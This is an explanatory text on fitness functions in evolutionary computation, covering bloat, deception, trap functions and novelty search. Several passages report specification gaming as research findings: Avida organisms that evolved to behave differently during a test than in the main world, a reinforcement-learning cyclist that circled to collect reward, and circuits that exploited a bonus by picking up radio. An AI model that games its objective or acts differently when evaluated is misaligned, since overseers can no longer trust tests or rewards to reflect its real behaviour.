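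Stephens gives a more general definition of effective fitness in *"Effective" Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems*. Let *P(t)* be a type's share of the population in generation *t* and *f̄(t)* the average score. The type's effective fitness is the number *f*ₑ that makes *P(t + 1)* = *P(t)* × *f*ₑ/*f̄(t)*. This is the score the type would need for selection alone to change its share as much as selection, mutation and crossover do together.

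The two kinds of fitness can differ greatly. In one of Stephens's examples, a genotype has two bits. The genotypes 00 and 11 score 1, while 01 and 10 score 0, so only 00 and 11 become parents. But if they are equally common, half of all couples have one of each, and crossover turns their children into 01 and 10. Half of every generation therefore scores zero, and selection can't reduce that share. Something similar could happen when evolving a walking robot if one good gait leads with the left legs and another with the right.

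Mutation also affects which gait evolves. Suppose each of the robot's 24 numbers has a 5 per cent chance of changing in each child. In one gait, a change to any of 12 numbers makes the robot fall, while in another only two numbers are that sensitive. About 54 per cent of the first gait's children avoid these changes, against 90 per cent of the second's. If a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its distance, the first gait has to travel about 1.7 times as far as the second to produce as many undamaged children.

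### Survival of the flattest

In 2001, Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and two colleagues tested this effect in Avida, a virtual world of digital organisms that compete for processor time. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one with an average of 0.5 mutations per genome in each round of copying and the other with 2. They chose the 12 pairs that differed most in copying speed. When there were no mutations, the strain from the low-mutation population copied itself at least 50 per cent faster in all 12 pairs, and more than ten times faster in two of them.

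The researchers then made the two strains of each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. Wilke and Adami report that the faster strain always won at low rates and always lost and died out at high rates. By the simple formula, a strain that copies itself ten times more slowly can win only if its copies survive mutation more than ten times as often.

The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". If height on a map of genotypes represents copying speed, the fast strain sits on a tall, narrow peak and the slow one on a low, broad hill. A mutation is a step to one side, which on the narrow peak usually causes a large drop in copying speed.

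Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the contests and found a weakness in the original design. Avida gives each organism a random priority at the start so that they don't all try to use the processor at once, and the first team had reused the same set of priorities in every contest between a given pair. With new priorities each time, one pair showed no clear pattern. In eight of the other 11, the slow strain needed a higher mutation rate to win than the first team had reported, and the average mutation rate at which the winner changed rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome. The main result held, because the slow strains still won when mutations were frequent enough.

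This also happens outside Avida. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of lethal mutations fell as the networks evolved, and the share with little or no effect rose.

An engineer normally wants the best single design and won't mutate it after the search ends, so resistance to mutation has no value in itself. It may still help, because a lens that focuses after small random changes to its thicknesses should also tolerate small manufacturing errors. But the engineer can't count on this, since the evolved imaging lens that Thibault and his colleagues tested was more sensitive to such errors than the expert's. Many programs copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, which at least keeps the search from losing a delicate design it has found.

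The same pressure can act on the search's own settings. Stephens describes an experiment in which each genotype included its own mutation and crossover rates, which had no effect on its score. The task was to find the best number between 0 and 63, which was at first 10 or 11 but changed to 63 once 60 per cent of the population had found it. Average mutation rates fell while the population was settling on the first answer, rose after the change and then fell again. Genotypes with high rates were more likely to have a child that found the new answer, and that child inherited the high rate. A comparison search using fixed rates that the experimenters had thought optimal never found 63.

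### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming often represents a program as a tree, in which each node is an operation or an input. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from the other. Over many generations the trees tend to grow very large, although the fitness function does not reward length. Researchers call this bloat, which *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) defines as program growth "without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

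In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) ran genetic programming for far longer than usual. Each program was a tree that had to act as a six-input multiplexer. Its score was the number of correct answers on all 64 possible inputs, so there were no untested cases to exploit. In one typical run, all 500 programs had a perfect score by generation 312. They kept growing anyway, and the run ended at generation 5,355 when a tree reached the limit of a million nodes. On average, only about 500 nodes in a tree affected its output. In longer runs without this limit, some trees passed 100 million nodes.

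Most of the remaining nodes sat under an operation whose result was fixed. If one input to an AND is always 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so the branch that computes the other input can change or grow without affecting the output.

Useless code of this kind can still raise effective fitness. Suppose a program has 50 working nodes, and crossover replaces a branch at a random node. If the tree has 100 nodes, half of all cuts hit working code. If it has 1,000, only 5 per cent do. Both programs have the same score, but 50 per cent of the shorter one's children are intact, against 95 per cent of the longer one's. This is the protection theory of bloat, and it is one of several:

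- Harmless cuts tend to add code. A cut inside a useless branch of six nodes can remove six nodes at most, but the branch that replaces it may be any size.
- Crossover produces uneven siblings. If two trees of 40 nodes exchange branches of 35 and 5, the children have 10 and 70 nodes. The average is still 40, but the small tree is probably too short to solve the problem, so the large one becomes the parent.
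- There are more long ways than short ways to write the same program, so a search that wanders among equally good programs drifts towards long ones.
- Useless code spreads because it sits next to useful code and crossover copies them together.

*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) and *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) list these theories and some variants without choosing between them. Selection plays a part in all of the theories. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites 1994 work by Walter Tackett, which found that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and didn't occur when the program did not use fitness.

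At least one system provides direct evidence that extra code can protect working code from mutation. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) describes competing programs that did all their useful work in one short burst and then died, so any later instructions never ran. But longer programs still did better than shorter ones with identical working code. Each program could mutate at most once, so extra instructions made the mutation less likely to hit one that mattered. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters instead gave every instruction its own fixed chance of mutating, because extra length no longer protected the working code.

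Langdon's trees fit the same explanation. Even after generation 312, crossover occasionally broke a program. In 90 per cent of these cases, the parent that supplied the root of the tree was smaller than average. Each parent was the best of seven programs drawn at random, so a broken program almost never became a parent, and small trees lost descendants slightly more often than large ones. One broken program in a population of 500 affects only about 14 of the 1,000 groups of seven from which the next parents are chosen, but over thousands of generations that was enough to keep the trees growing. Protection doesn't explain everything he saw, because average size also fell for long periods and he couldn't establish why.

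### What a length penalty changes

The obvious remedy is to penalise length, but this can make the search favour programs that give wrong answers. Suppose a program's score is the number of tests it passes minus 0.01 for each node. A program with 500 nodes that passes all 64 tests scores 59, while a program with 50 nodes that passes only 60 tests scores 59.5. The designer wanted to save memory, but this penalty also makes one correct answer worth the same as saving 100 nodes.

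*Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* describes two methods that don't need a fixed trade-off between score and length. The first selects the shorter of two programs only when their scores are equal. The second treats score and length as separate objectives and keeps a program unless another is better on one and at least as good on the other. The second method also keeps some very short programs that fail nearly every test, and the designer has to choose among the remaining programs at the end.

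Breaking ties in favour of the shorter program is harmless if the tests are complete, as they were for the multiplexer. When tests are incomplete, code that no test uses looks the same as useless code. In software repair, a program that has lost its untested features passes as many tests as one that has kept them, and it is shorter, so the tie-break favours false repairs that delete features.

A hard limit on program size creates no preference for shorter programs until a program reaches the limit. But it can exclude a correct solution if the designer sets it too low, and the designer usually doesn't know in advance how long a correct solution has to be.

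### Noise and the choice of parents

The method of choosing parents also affects which candidates succeed. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to distance travelled, robots that travel 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6 metres have chances of 5, 15 and 80 per cent. If the designer instead measures from a line ten metres behind the start, the distances become 10.1, 10.3 and 11.6 metres, and the chances become about 32, 32 and 36 per cent. The robots and their ranking are the same, but selection now barely favours the best robot. A method that uses only the ranking, such as taking the best of seven random candidates, gives each robot the same chance under both measurements.

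Noisy trials make the selection method matter more. Suppose 100 of 200 robots have a steady gait that always covers 1 metre. The other 100 have an erratic gait that covers 3 metres in one trial out of ten and 0.5 metres in the rest, for an average of 0.75 metres. After one trial each, about ten erratic robots have travelled 3 metres. If the program breeds only from the top ten robots, all the parents will probably be erratic, and the better gait will disappear in one generation. If each robot's chance of breeding is instead proportional to the distance it travelled, the erratic robots supply about 43 per cent of the parents, down from half of the population.

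The designer wrote the same fitness function in both cases. Breeding from the top ten made it reward an occasional very good trial. That suits a designer who needs a single record jump, but not a designer who needs a reliable walker. Averaging over several trials would reduce the problem but would take more computing time.

### Tierra and its parasites

Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, had no fitness function. Ray put a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself into a block of memory, and he made the copying slightly unreliable. Each of the resulting programs, or organisms, got a short turn on the processor. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed organisms, generally the oldest first, though organisms whose instructions failed moved up the queue.

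These rules select organisms without comparing them with a goal. An organism that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more copies before the reaper reaches it. If each organism gets equal processor time, one with half as many instructions can copy itself about twice as often, so shorter organisms spread. *The Struggle for Existence* similarly found that useless code died out when organisms had to use their own limited processor time on it. The opposite happens in genetic programming, where the program that runs the search does the copying, so a tree of a million nodes is at no disadvantage.

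Parasites arose from another rule. An organism could write only in its own memory and in the space for its offspring, but it could read and run instructions anywhere. To call its copying routine, it searched nearby memory for a pattern of instructions that marked where the routine began. Some organisms appeared that had 45 instructions and no copying routine. When one of them searched for the pattern, it found a neighbour's routine and used that to copy itself.

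The parasite had to copy only 45 instructions, so it reproduced faster than its hosts. It couldn't take over, because without hosts nearby it had no copying routine to run. Later, some hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, and then others evolved that exploited them by taking over their processor time. Ray hadn't asked for any of these programs, but each could reproduce under the rules he had written.

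### Rewards in Avida

Avida, which came a few years later, also uses self-copying programs but puts each organism in its own cell on a grid. Researchers can reward particular behaviour, but they do not specify an organism's final form. In that sense, Caltech's account of the 2001 experiment is right that evolution in Avida has no target specified in advance.

Some experiments with digital organisms give extra processor time to organisms that complete logical operations on numbers they receive. In *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?*, a file sets which operations earn a reward and thereby defines the fitness landscape. One of the paper's two files rewarded every possible operation on one, two or three inputs, and organisms did well there by completing as many as they could.

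The size of the reward matters as much as which operations are rewarded. Suppose an operation makes an organism's copying cycle 20 per cent longer. If the reward doubles its processor time, the organism copies itself at 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times its previous rate. If the reward adds only 10 per cent, the rate falls to 1.1/1.2, or about 92 per cent, of what it was, and selection removes the operation. Setting the size of the reward is therefore much like choosing the weights in a fitness function.

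### A filter that selected for its own failure

Charles Ofria was also using Avida when he tried to stop his organisms from evolving faster copying. Lehman and colleagues explain that he was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms in Avida can gain from completing rewarded operations, which speeds up copying, or from resisting mutation. Ofria wanted to observe only the second effect, so he deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test.

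Ofria's test was meant only to remove organisms, but it also changed which traits were an advantage. Mutants that copied themselves faster everywhere died at once, while those that did so in the main world but not in the test survived and outbred their neighbours. Behaving differently in the two places had brought no benefit before Ofria added the test, but it became the only way for a lineage to speed up.

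The random strategy that followed Ofria's first repair worked for the same reason. An organism that performed a rewarded operation half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so a lineage that passed once could keep making exact copies without another test. Ofria's final method worked in the main world, so organisms had no separate test in which to behave differently.

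Any filter that removes candidates for what they do under particular conditions creates this kind of pressure. How much it matters depends on whether a candidate can detect those conditions or vary its behaviour by chance, and on how much it gains once it has passed. A rule that rejects lenses longer than 44 millimetres causes few problems, because a lens can't be short during the test and long in use.

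### Does removing the score remove the specification?

A fitness function determines which candidates reproduce and describes, more or less well, what somebody wants. Without one, the rules of the simulated world still determine which candidates reproduce. In Tierra, Ray could give each organism equal processor time or time in proportion to its length. With equal time, an organism of 45 instructions can copy itself about 1.8 times as often as one of 80, an advantage that disappears with proportional time. This choice therefore has much the same effect as adding or removing a length penalty.

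Somebody chose the rules of Tierra and Avida and could have chosen others. If Ray had stopped organisms from running each other's code, the 45-instruction parasites couldn't have reproduced. The rules can therefore count as a specification, even though nobody calls the laws of physics a specification of the animals that evolved under them. Vié and colleagues draw a similar line when they call the criteria of fitness implicit in nature and explicit in most genetic algorithms.

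Selection pressures are harder to see in the rules of a simulated world than in a formula. Anyone can see what a length penalty favours, but the rule that allowed parasites was about access to memory. This does no harm if the aim is to find out what evolves. If a researcher wants a particular result, as Ofria did, the rules have to serve as a fitness function, and they can fail in the same ways.

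## When the right goal gives the wrong directions

A fitness function can score finished candidates correctly and still lead the search away from the best one. Suppose robots are scored by the distance they cover, and only a robot that walks can get the highest score. Early in the search, a robot that dives may cover 1.6 metres, while one that takes a single shaky step and falls covers 0.4. The search keeps the robot that dives, although the other may need far fewer changes before it can walk.

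### A trap with four bits

The trap functions that David Ackley introduced in 1987 show this failure with simple arithmetic. Yang's *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search* gives the general formula. One such function scores four-bit strings by their number of ones, *u*. The string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 − *u*.

| Ones in the string | Number of strings | Fitness | Flips needed to reach 1111 |
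|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A hill-climber is a search with a single candidate. It flips a random bit, keeps the change if the score rises, and stops when no flip helps. Suppose it starts from 0110, which scores 1. Flipping a zero gives three ones and a score of 0, so the climber rejects that change. Flipping a one gives 0100 or 0010, which score 2. From either, the only improvement is 0000, which scores 3. All four neighbours of 0000 score 2, so the climber stops at 0000, which differs from 1111 in every bit.

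The climber reaches 1111 only if it starts there, or if it starts from a string with three ones and flips the remaining zero first. Averaged over all 16 starting strings, its chance of reaching 1111 is 1 in 8.

A program can solve a four-bit trap by trying all 16 strings, so Yang joined ten copies of a similar trap into one 40-bit string and added up their scores. The climber's chance of solving all ten is (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion. With the scores in the table, it would typically finish with about 31 points out of 40, which looks like a fairly good result.

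### Fitness-distance correlation

In 1995 Forrest and Jones proposed fitness-distance correlation, a measure of how well a score guides a search. Jones's *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995) compares fitness functions to the heuristic functions of artificial intelligence, which estimate how far a candidate is from the goal. A score is a good guide in this sense if it rises as candidates get closer to the goal.

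The measure is the ordinary correlation coefficient between fitness, *F*, and distance to the nearest best solution, *D*, which is Cov(*F*, *D*)/(σ_F σ_D). For the trap, the distance is the number of flips in the last column of the table. Over all 16 strings, the mean fitness is 21/16, or 1.3125, the mean distance is 2, and the mean of their product is 3. The covariance is 3 − 2 × 1.3125 = 0.375. The standard deviations are about 1.102 for fitness and 1 for distance, so the correlation is about +0.34.

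The plus sign means fitness tends to rise as a string gets further from the solution. A score that counted the ones would have a correlation of −1. Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues give the usual thresholds, which Jones found by experiment, in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*. Problems with a correlation of +0.15 or above are misleading, those at −0.15 or below are easy, and those in between are difficult because fitness and distance are hardly related.

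The trap is worse than the correlation of +0.34 suggests. Without the string 1111, the correlation would be exactly +1, because every other string's fitness equals its distance minus 1. In an eight-bit trap of the same form, where the solution is one string in 256, the correlation rises to about +0.92.

Calculating the distance requires knowing the solution, so the measure is more useful for studying test problems than for checking a new fitness function. The correlation also depends on how one measures distance. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a problem in which fitness falls the more often a string switches between zeros and ones. The solution was a string of all ones, and with distance measured in bit flips, the correlation was practically zero. By the thresholds, an evolutionary search should have done about as well on this problem as random search.

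It was in fact fairly easy for a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that typically works on strings of bits and relies heavily on crossover. With 24 bits, all 200 of Altenberg's runs found the solution, after about 56,000 evaluations on average, although there were 16.8 million possible strings. With 50 bits, 41 per cent of runs succeeded, and those runs tested only about a billionth of the possible strings. Crossover explains the difference, so whether a score misleads a search can depend on how the search produces new strings. For example, 000111 and 111000 are each three flips from 111111, but cutting both in the middle and exchanging halves produces 111111 in one step.

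### What counts as deception?

David Goldberg introduced the term deception in 1987, in a theory of how genetic algorithms work. In this theory, the algorithm finds short patterns of bits that score well on average, called building blocks, and crossover combines them into longer ones. Lehman and Stanley give his original definition, which is that a problem is deceptive if combining its lower-order building blocks doesn't lead to the best solution.

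The four-bit trap meets this definition. Strings that start with 0 average 1.5, while those that start with 1 average 1.125. By symmetry, 0 also has the higher average in every other position. The best pair of bits is 00, with an average of 2 against 1.25 for 11, and the best three bits are 000, with 2.5 against 2 for 111. 1111 comes out ahead of 0000 only when all four bits are considered together. Darrell Whitley called such a problem fully deceptive.

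Researchers soon disagreed about how much deception mattered. Das and Whitley (1991) took one side in *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*, and Grefenstette (1992) took the other in *Deception Considered Harmful*. Grefenstette objected to explanations that use a pattern's average over all possible strings, because a running search evaluates only the strings in its current population. If half the population is 0000 and half is 1111, strings starting with 1 average 4 and those starting with 0 average 3, so the first bit no longer misleads the search.

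In *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, Forrest and Mitchell (1993) argue that deception is neither necessary nor sufficient for difficulty. A genetic algorithm can easily solve a problem that is only slightly deceptive. It can also fail for other reasons, as it did on a set of functions Reiko Tanese designed. Each function added up 32 terms, and each term depended on whether eight particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Getting seven of the eight bits right gives no information about the term, so partial solutions neither guide the search nor mislead it.

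On 32-bit versions, neither the genetic algorithm nor repeated hill-climbing found the best string in 20 runs. The genetic algorithm's best results averaged 88 per cent of the maximum and the hill-climber's 95 per cent. When Forrest and Mitchell spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, the genetic algorithm found the best string in 19 runs out of 20, although there were vastly more strings to search. They concluded that the 32-bit versions were hard mainly because the terms overlapped. Flipping one bit usually changed several terms at once, so improving one term often made another worse.

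Part of this dispute is about wording. Yang observes that most problems probably contain some deception, since it would be surprising if every short pattern agreed with every longer one. If any such disagreement counts as deception, Whitley's claim may well be true of most hard problems, but it does little to explain why they are hard. The dispute also depends on what counts as success. Forrest and Mitchell point out that in some supposedly deceptive problems the runner-up is almost as good as the best solution, so an engineer would be happy with either.

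Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable time. This suits robots, which have no obvious building blocks, but taken literally it includes almost every kind of failure. For example, a fitness function that gives 1 to the all-ones string and 0 to every other string would count as deceptive if the strings were long enough, even though it doesn't lead the search in any direction. They explain the term more narrowly, as meaning that following fitness is unlikely to uncover a path to the objective. Deception in that sense is a cause of failure, and one can look for it by checking whether candidates close to a solution score worse than candidates far from it.

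### Stepping stones and ambitious goals

In the trap, 1110 is one flip from the solution but has the lowest score of all. It is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate from which the search can reach a solution. Lehman and Stanley compare this problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. People must push their fingers further in before they can get free, but a score for how far the fingers have moved out would penalise that step.

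Lehman and Stanley suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write an objective function that leads to it. A simple statistical argument supports this. Suppose a solution requires a fixed sequence of improvements, and each has a 90 per cent chance of raising the score. The chance that the score rises at every step is 59 per cent for five steps but only 0.5 per cent for 50.

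That calculation assumes a single path. If there are 1,000 independent paths of 50 steps, the chance that the score rises at every step of at least one is over 99 per cent, though real paths share steps and so aren't independent. Whether ambitious goals are deceptive therefore depends on how the number of paths grows as solutions become more complex, and nobody knows this for problems such as walking.

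The direct evidence is limited. Lehman and Stanley cite earlier attempts to evolve complex behaviour that ran into this difficulty. In their own experiments, novelty search beat a distance-based score, but they tested it only on a maze and a two-legged walker. They also point out that natural evolution produced complex organisms without a final objective. This is weaker support than it may seem, because natural evolution didn't have to produce any particular organism, whereas an engineer who wants a walking robot can't accept one that swims instead.

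There are also counterexamples. AlphaEvolve matched or improved on the best known solutions to many mathematical problems by following a score, though it also had a language model and advice from mathematicians. A problem can be hard for people without being deceptive. The claim would be easier to test with a measure of ambition that doesn't depend on the outcome, because without one people may be tempted to call a goal modest once a search has reached it.

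### Remedies that keep the objective

Most remedies keep the objective but change how the search uses it. One group, diversity maintenance, stops a single kind of candidate from taking over. In fitness sharing, for example, similar candidates divide their score between them. If only identical strings share, and the population has 190 copies of 0000, each copy's score falls from 3 to 3/190, or about 0.016. A lone 0011 keeps its full score of 1 and now has a large advantage. But a lone 0111 still scores 0, so sharing helps the search enter the valley but not cross it.

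Another method in this group, the Fitness Uniform Selection Scheme, rewards candidates for having a rare fitness value, whether high or low. It would keep strings with three ones because a score of 0 is as distinctive as any other. It works less well when different behaviours get the same score, as a dive and a few good steps might. Lehman and Stanley warn that diversity methods can fail if dead ends are very common or if differences between genotypes don't correspond to differences in behaviour.

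Yang's remedy finds bits on which at least 85 per cent of the population agree, and occasionally flips them all at once. On ten joined copies of a three-bit deceptive problem, this raised the number of successful runs from 31 to 86 out of 100 at one mutation rate and from 5 to 81 at a lower one. At a third, higher rate it made little difference. The method suits these problems unusually well because, as Whitley had proved, the misleading answer in a fully deceptive problem is the solution with every bit flipped. Few real design problems are likely to have that property.

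A search can also learn which bits affect fitness as a group. If it found that a 40-bit string consisted of ten separate four-bit traps, it could try all 16 settings of each block in turn and solve the whole problem in 160 evaluations.

#### Staged tasks

In incremental evolution, the designer sets a series of increasingly difficult tasks. A robot that must cross a room full of rubble might first evolve on a flat floor, then on a floor with low obstacles, and only then among the rubble. This gives the first generations something they can achieve, but the designer has to guess which intermediate tasks will lead to the final one. On the flat floor, a fast shuffle may beat a gait that lifts the feet. If the whole population shuffles by the time the obstacles appear, the first stage has made the second one harder.

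#### Several objectives

A search with several objectives can keep a candidate that is poor on one of them if it is good on another. Suppose the designer adds the number of ones as a second objective in the trap. The string 0000 scores 3 on the original objective and 0 on the new one, while 1110 scores 0 and 3. Neither string is better on both, so the search can keep both, and 1110 is one flip from the solution. Adding the number of zeros instead would not help, because 0000 would then beat 1110 on both objectives. Lehman and Stanley note that extra objectives can make a problem easier or harder.

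Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split the existing objective into parts instead of adding a new one. One of their tasks was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of a board exactly once. The ordinary score is the number of squares visited before the knight breaks a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may look nothing like a complete one. They divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and scored each region separately.

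To choose a parent, their program puts the regions in a random order. It keeps the candidates that did best in the first region, then the best of those in the second, and so on. A short tour that covers a neglected corner can therefore become a parent when that corner comes first. With 16 or 64 regions, the method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate found in each of many behavioural categories. It also found the best solution to a deceptive maze faster.

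These results, averaged over ten runs of each method, show that a search can get past some deception without an explicit reward for diversity. The designer still has to choose the regions, although Boldi and colleagues found that different ways of dividing the score worked about equally well. When the task was to find efficient routes to many parts of a maze, MAP-Elites generally explored more of the maze.

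#### Coevolution

In coevolution, candidates get their scores from contests with other evolving candidates. Ideally, the opponents improve at about the same rate, so each generation faces a challenge it can just about meet. This has produced some impressive results, but Lehman and Stanley list several ways it can fail. Both sides may settle into mediocre play that neither can improve on. They may also cycle through the same strategies, as when one strategy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. If one side becomes so strong that it wins every contest, all its opponents score zero and selection has no basis for choosing among them.

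### When hints become goals

The most direct remedy is to add points for behaviour that should lead towards the solution. But the search selects on the total score, so a candidate can earn the extra points without getting any closer to the solution. Layzell added such a reward for a strong signal, and it favoured circuits that picked up radio.

The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a distant goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learnt to ride in circles around its starting point. Suppose each metre towards the goal earns one point and the goal is 1,000 metres away. A circle with a radius of 20 metres earns about 40 points per lap, so 26 laps earn more than riding straight to the goal.

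A penalty for moving away would fix this. If each metre away loses one point, a complete lap adds nothing to the score, and the total is the starting distance minus the final distance. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this result. If each situation is assigned a number, a bonus for the change in that number doesn't alter which policy is best, provided the bonus is suitably adjusted when later rewards count for less. In a trial of fixed length, however, this is guaranteed only if the number has the same final value in every trial, and the distance to a goal doesn't. The corrected bonus can still mislead the search, because it penalises any detour round a wall.

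Another safeguard is to make the hints small, but this can fail when the search compares average scores. Suppose a robot earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal and up to 100 more for how close it finishes. In any single trial, a robot that reaches the goal outscores one that doesn't. But a robot that reaches it in 5 per cent of trials and falls at the start in the rest averages about 55 points, while one that always stops against a wall near the goal may average 90. The search then selects the second robot, even though only the first ever reaches the goal.

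### Additions that change the best solution

Doncieux and Mouret distinguish goal refiners, which change the best solution, from process helpers, which don't. A designer can tell which kind such an addition is by asking whether the best candidate would stay the same with it included.

In the trap, adding 2*u* to the score is a process helper. Strings with zero to four 1s then score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12, so each additional 1 raises the score and 1111 is still the best string. If the designer guesses wrongly and adds half a point for each 0 instead, 0000 scores 5 while 1111 still scores 4, so this addition changes the goal. If the number of 0s were a separate objective, 1111 would still have the best original score, and the search could keep it if it ever appeared.

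Doncieux and Mouret also distinguish additions that require knowledge of how to solve the task from those that don't. A designer who awards points for lifting a foot is assuming that walking robots lift their feet. Fitness sharing doesn't require any assumptions about walking, but the designer still needs a way to decide which candidates are similar.

Nelson and colleagues classify whole fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution. Applied to the walking robot, their classes look like this:

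| Class of fitness function | Example for the walking robot | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Match recorded joint movements from a good walker | Very high |
| Behavioural | Points for swinging opposite legs together | High |
| Functional incremental | Score balance first, then steps, then distance | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Distance plus points for swinging opposite legs together | Moderate |
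| Environmental incremental | Score distance throughout, but make the floor rougher | Moderate |
| Competitive | Races against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Whether the robot crossed the room | Very low |

A robot trained to match a recorded walk probably won't discover a better one. A search that uses the aggregate score at the bottom of the table may never start to improve.

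The two incremental classes have an advantage over a permanent bonus. If the last stage uses only the original score, earlier hints can affect where that stage starts but not how it ranks candidates. A robot that earned points for balance by standing still would lose them when the score changed to distance, and robots that walk would replace it unless it started walking too.

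## Novelty search: selecting for difference instead of progress

Novelty search deals with deception by selecting candidates for being different and using the goal only to decide when to stop. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and tested it more thoroughly in a 2011 paper. They reasoned that nobody can tell in advance which candidates are stepping stones, so a search should keep anything really new and continue from there.

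### A car that nobody planned

Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website he and his students built at the University of Central Florida for breeding pictures. It showed a user 15 similar images, each drawn by a small neural network. The user clicked on one, and the site made 15 new images by randomly altering its network. The site had no target, and people typically clicked on whatever they found most interesting.

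According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019), Stanley was breeding images from an alien face in 2007 when its round eyes happened to move down and began to look like wheels. He kept going and ended up with an image of a sports car. When he traced the ancestry of other interesting images on the site, he found that nearly all of them had descended from something that looked completely different.

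A search that scored images by their likeness to a car would probably have discarded the alien face. But Picbreeder's users still judged the images at every step by choosing the ones that interested them. Novelty search has to replace that judgement with something a program can calculate, so it uses novelty as a proxy for interestingness. The two can differ, because a robot that falls over at a new angle is novel, but few people would find it interesting.

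### How the method works

The designer first chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the place where it stopped. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
2. It measures the distance from that behaviour to those of the current population and of the archive, a stored record of earlier candidates.
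3. It averages the distances to the *k* nearest of these behaviours. The result is the candidate's novelty.
4. Candidates with the highest novelty become parents.
5. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold enter the archive.
6. The program checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stops if one has.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour of *x* and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *k*. This number replaces the fitness score, and the rest of the evolutionary loop can stay the same.

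Suppose *k* is 2, the distance is the squared straight-line distance, and three earlier robots stopped at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A robot that stops at (1,1) is at a squared distance of 1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. For a robot that stops at (5,5), both distances are 41, so its novelty is 41. These scores are the same wherever the goal is. Even if the goal is at (1,2), the search is more likely to breed from the robot at (5,5) than from the one at (1,1).

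That advantage doesn't last. Once (5,5) is on record, a robot that stops at (5,6) scores 25.5, and the next robot, stopping at (6,5), scores only 1.5. A fitness function would give the thousandth robot in a dead end the same score as the first, but novelty falls as more robots stop in the same area.

Limiting the average to the nearest neighbours changes which robots score highest. Suppose earlier robots stopped at 0, 1, 9 and 10 metres along a corridor, and the program uses plain distances. With *k* = 2, a new robot at 5 metres scores 4 and another at 10 metres scores 0.5. If the program averaged over all four earlier robots instead, the new robots would score 4.5 and 5, so the crowded end would score higher than the empty middle. In 2015, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen compared several values of *k* in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*. A *k* of 15 worked well throughout, while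 averaging over the whole population without an archive gave the worst results of any version of novelty search they tried.

The same arithmetic shows how novelty search escapes the four-bit trap, where fitness leads to 0000 and the solution is 1111. Let a string's behaviour be its number of ones, and suppose the search has recorded behaviours 0, 1 and 2. With *k* = 2 and squared distances, another 0000 has a novelty score of 0.5, while 1110 has a score of 2.5. The search therefore breeds from 1110, the stepping stone that a fitness-based search rejects. The number of ones is a convenient description of a string, which helps, but the designer has to choose it.

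### Mazes and a two-legged robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a fitness-based search in two enclosed mazes. A neural network drove each simulated robot, using six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. Both searches evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The fitness-based search scored a robot by how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. Novelty search scored it by the squared distances between its stopping place and those of other robots. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal.

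The medium maze had dead ends that led close to the goal. In the hard maze, the search had to go through areas of much lower fitness to find a solution. As a control, a third search chose parents at random.

In another experiment, a simulated robot with two legs and no torso had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Fitness was the squared distance it covered. For novelty search, the robot's behaviour was defined as the position of its centre of mass at one-second intervals.

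| Result | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that found a solution | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard maze: runs that found a solution | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Two-legged robot: average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |
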